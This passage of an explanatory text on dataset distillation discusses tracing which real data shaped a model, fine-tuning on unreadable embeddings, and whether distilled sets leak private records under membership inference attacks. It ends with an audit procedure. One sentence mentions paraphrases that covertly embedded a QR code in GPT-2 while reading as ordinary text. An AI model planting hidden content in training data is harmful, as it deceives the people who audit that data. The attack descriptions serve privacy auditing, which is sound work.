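Synthetic data can also help to identify the real data behind a model's predictions. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching*, create synthetic images that make a trained network forget part of its training data:

1. Divide the real images into clusters of similar images, ten per category.
2. Create one synthetic image for each cluster, with a gradient that points in the opposite direction to the cluster's own gradient during training.
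3. Choose some clusters at random and fine-tune the trained network on their synthetic images, which approximates training without those clusters.
4. Repeat this with other random choices, then fit a score for each cluster's effect on a prediction.

In the three-number model, $\theta$ is 2 after training, and the slope for the 5 is −3. At the same $\theta$, the slope for a synthetic value of −1 is +3. One step of size 0.5 on that value moves $\theta$ to 0.5, which is also the result of retraining without the 5. More steps would move $\theta$ towards −1, so the fine-tuning has to stop after the first.

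Ye and colleagues tested the method by finding the cluster with the highest score for a test image, retraining the network from scratch without that cluster, and measuring how much the prediction changed. The table shows the average squared change, multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

| Method of choosing the cluster | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
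| Influence functions | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Best other method tested | 10.4 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Synthetic set | 10.8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The lead is clear only on CIFAR-100, and each average covers just 20 test images. Ye and colleagues scored whole clusters because a single example rarely makes much difference to a network, but this means the method can't find one mislabelled photograph.

Another test removed the MNIST images that seemed least useful. Removing 10% of the images this way raised accuracy from 95.7% to 95.9%, while removing 10% at random lowered it to 92.8%. Removing 20% at random lowered it to 74.6%, a surprisingly steep fall for an easy dataset, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

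The method explains an existing network's predictions, so it doesn't show which real data influenced an ordinary distilled set. But it suggests a way to make summaries easier to trace, by creating each synthetic image from a known group of real images and recording the groups.

### Why looking at the examples is not enough

Ye and colleagues also suggest that their synthetic images protect privacy because they show only indistinct patterns. That inference is unsafe. It is also unsafe to assume that an ordinary-looking example has an ordinary effect, since the paraphrases that embedded a QR code in GPT-2 still read like slightly odd encyclopaedia articles.

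Training data can also be useful when people can't read it. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) convert passages of web text to embeddings, then adjust the embeddings so that a training step on them would lower the loss on a set of reference texts. They don't require the adjusted embeddings to resemble language, and they fine-tune models on them directly.

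They tested this on six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the embeddings worked about as well as fine-tuning on the original passages, and often slightly better. With the smallest model and the least data, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 32.7% to 33.0% after fine-tuning on the original passages and to 34.2% after fine-tuning on the embeddings.

These gains are small, and part of the training data was still readable, because only the inputs had changed and the model still had to predict the original next tokens. The optimised inputs were also not text, and Zhang and colleagues converted them to the nearest tokens only to inspect them. The experiment shows that an auditor who reads the converted tokens may see little of what makes the data effective, but it doesn't show that a file of gibberish can teach a model as well as a textbook.

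Watching a model learn an example may give a better description of it. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) does this for text written by language models. For each example, it records the average probability that a model gives to the right answer during training, how much this probability varies, and how often the model's answer is correct. Examples whose probability stays low are hard to learn, and those whose probability varies a lot tend to be ambiguous. These measurements can separate texts that look equally fluent, but an example that is easy to learn may still teach the model something unwanted.

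### Does distillation protect privacy?

A hospital might want to publish a synthetic dataset instead of its patients' records. It can test whether this is safe with a membership inference attack, an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the original data.

Dong and colleagues argued that distillation provides privacy as a by-product, and their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They proved that if $m$ synthetic examples summarise $n$ real ones, removing a real example changes the distribution of trained models by at most an amount proportional to $m/n$. The proof assumes linear features and does not cover synthetic examples initialised from real ones.

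Dong and colleagues measured an attack's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. For CIFAR-10 sets made by distribution matching from random noise, with one synthetic image for every hundred real ones, the advantage was 1.06% ± 1.20%. For a random 1% of the real images, it was 92.8%. They acknowledged that starting from real images instead of noise was much less safe, as the attack's advantage on those images was 64.2%.

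In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found that the comparison was unfair. The attack had to judge every image in the dataset for distillation, but only the chosen images and an equal number of others for the random subset, which is far easier. When they tested the subset the same way as distillation, the attack's advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%, so distillation was not significantly safer than discarding 99% of the data.

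They also objected to the theory. If the synthetic images start as a random subset of the real ones, the subset's average is already close to the overall average. By the formula above, the images then barely change, and the "synthetic" set is almost a copy of real data. The proof also assumes that training draws its parameters from a particular distribution, which would provide privacy even without distillation.

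Their last objection was that an average can hide a complete failure for one person. They removed all but one or two images from a CIFAR-10 category, distilled the remaining data, and tried to tell from the trained models whether the second image had been included. They succeeded every time. The bound of $m/n$ offers no protection here because $n$ is only 1 or 2 for that category.

Carlini and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the probability of any outcome. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise during training. Carlini and colleagues cite a network trained this way that reached 64% accuracy with a strong formal privacy guarantee, while distribution matching reached 59% without one.

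Zhao and Zhang later carried out a more demanding test. They chose 500 CIFAR-10 images, gave them wrong labels so that networks would tend to memorise them, and included each one in half of 32 runs. The table shows how many of these images the attack identified when it wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of absent images as present. Guessing would identify 0.1% of them.

| Method | Starting images | Test accuracy | Mislabelled images identified |
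|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.8% | 100% |
| Coreset of often-forgotten images | – | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| Distribution matching | Private images | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching | Random noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Trajectory matching | Private images | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching | Images from another dataset | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| DP-SGD, moderate accuracy | – | 83.3% | 0.40% |
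| DP-SGD, high accuracy | – | 90.4% | 9.3% |

Nearly all the leakage came from the starting images. With distribution matching, the attack identified 89% of the mislabelled images that had been used as starting points and 0.16% of the others, much as the sensitivity formula would suggest. Coresets leak because they contain real examples. The rule that keeps often-forgotten images selected 74% of the mislabelled ones, compared with about 40% for a random choice.

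Starting from noise or from another dataset reduced the attack's success to nearly that of random guessing, but also lowered accuracy. The best such result, for trajectory matching, leaked slightly less than DP-SGD at moderate accuracy. But it was less accurate and took about 100 times as long, so Zhao and Zhang conclude that DP-SGD offers the better trade-off.

The attack also missed some leaks. When trajectory matching started from private images, the attack identified few of them, even though the synthetic images looked almost identical to the originals. A related technique uses one network to label synthetic images and then trains a second network on them. One synthetic image looked nothing like a private one but drew almost the same response from the first network, and so passed on what that network had memorised.

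Chen, Zhu and colleagues report much higher leakage and find that better synthetic sets leak more. For one large CIFAR-10 set, their attack identified 74.8% of members at the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%. However, they distilled 80% of the training images and took the "members" for their attack from the other 20%, so those members had no effect on the synthetic set. The attack may have learned to recognise which collection an image came from.

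They also found that a published synthetic set can reveal how its owner made it, a result that doesn't depend on membership. They tracked how the loss fell while a network trained on the set, and could usually tell which of 20 combinations of distillation method and architecture had produced it. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 80%, compared with 5% for guessing.

The critics' case has become somewhat stronger. No experiment discussed here supports the claim that distillation protects privacy by default, although careful initialisation clearly reduces the leakage that current attacks can detect. Some applied work, such as *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025), still infers strong protection partly from an average membership score, which could hide a few very exposed customers. Other researchers are combining distillation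 with deliberately added noise, as in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (2025).

### An audit procedure

An audit can address all three questions by changing one thing at a time and retraining. Most of these steps take little compute because summaries are small, but the last step requires making the summary again, which can take much longer than training on it.

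| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on the summary alone, under the conditions planned for actual use | Performance that came from earlier versions of the summary | Unwanted behaviour that the summary reliably teaches |
| Remove one item at a time | Items that the model depends on | Items that can replace each other |
| Remove groups of items | Redundancy and joint effects | Effects of groups that nobody tried |
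| Change the seed and the architecture | Results due to chance or to one kind of network | Effects limited to networks that nobody tried |
| Test behaviour outside the target loss | Side effects on the behaviour tested | Side effects on anything else |
| Make the summary again without certain real data | Which real data shaped it, and some privacy leaks | Leaks that a better attack would find |

A random set of real examples, the same size as the learned summary, is a useful comparison throughout an audit. Yang and colleagues used one to check whether synthetic images teach a network about categories other than their own, and found that synthetic images did this no more than real ones.

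Removing redundant items one at a time can make each seem worthless, as with duplicates in a training set. An auditor could feasibly test all 4,950 pairs in a summary of 100 images with short training runs, but there are far too many larger groups to test them all. The auditor can instead train on random subsets, fit scores to the results, as in *Datamodels*, and look for interactions in the subsets whose results the scores predict badly.

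The effect of a removal should be clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Recording the effect on each test example, not only the average, is also useful because an image that helps with yellow cars and hurts with red ones may have an average effect of zero.

A distilled dataset that matches the full dataset for one architecture can fall short for another. The set of 1,000 images per category matched the full dataset for a small convolutional network. When Zhao and Zhang used the same distillation method and trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on the distilled images, its accuracy was 84.5%, about 10 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

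The target loss isn't enough to audit a summary. Suppose a model predicts $ax_1+bx_2$ and every target example has $x_2=0$, so the target loss depends only on $a$. A summary could include an example that sets $b$ to 100, and the model would still pass every test on the target data, from any seed. A single test with $x_2=1$ would expose the problem. An auditor therefore has to decide what to test, such as accuracy for rare groups, responses to unusual inputs or changes in the parameters themselves. If a test finds a problem, repeating the removals and measuring their effect on it can identify the items responsible.

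The final step tests the whole process, including the choice of starting examples. Remaking the summary without one hospital's records or one photographer's pictures shows how much it depends on them. The sensitivity formula can suggest which groups to leave out first. As in other comparisons, this test needs several seeds, because two summaries of the same data can look completely different. Comparing the models trained on them is therefore better than comparing the summaries themselves.

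To test privacy, the auditor can plant unusual records in some of the runs and see whether an attack can tell which runs contain them, as Zhao and Zhang did. The auditor should also search for near-copies of real examples, because Zhao and Zhang's attack missed some. If both tests find nothing, the summary may still leak information to a stronger attack or expose a record more unusual than the planted ones. Ruling that out requires a formal guarantee, which has to come from how the summary was made.
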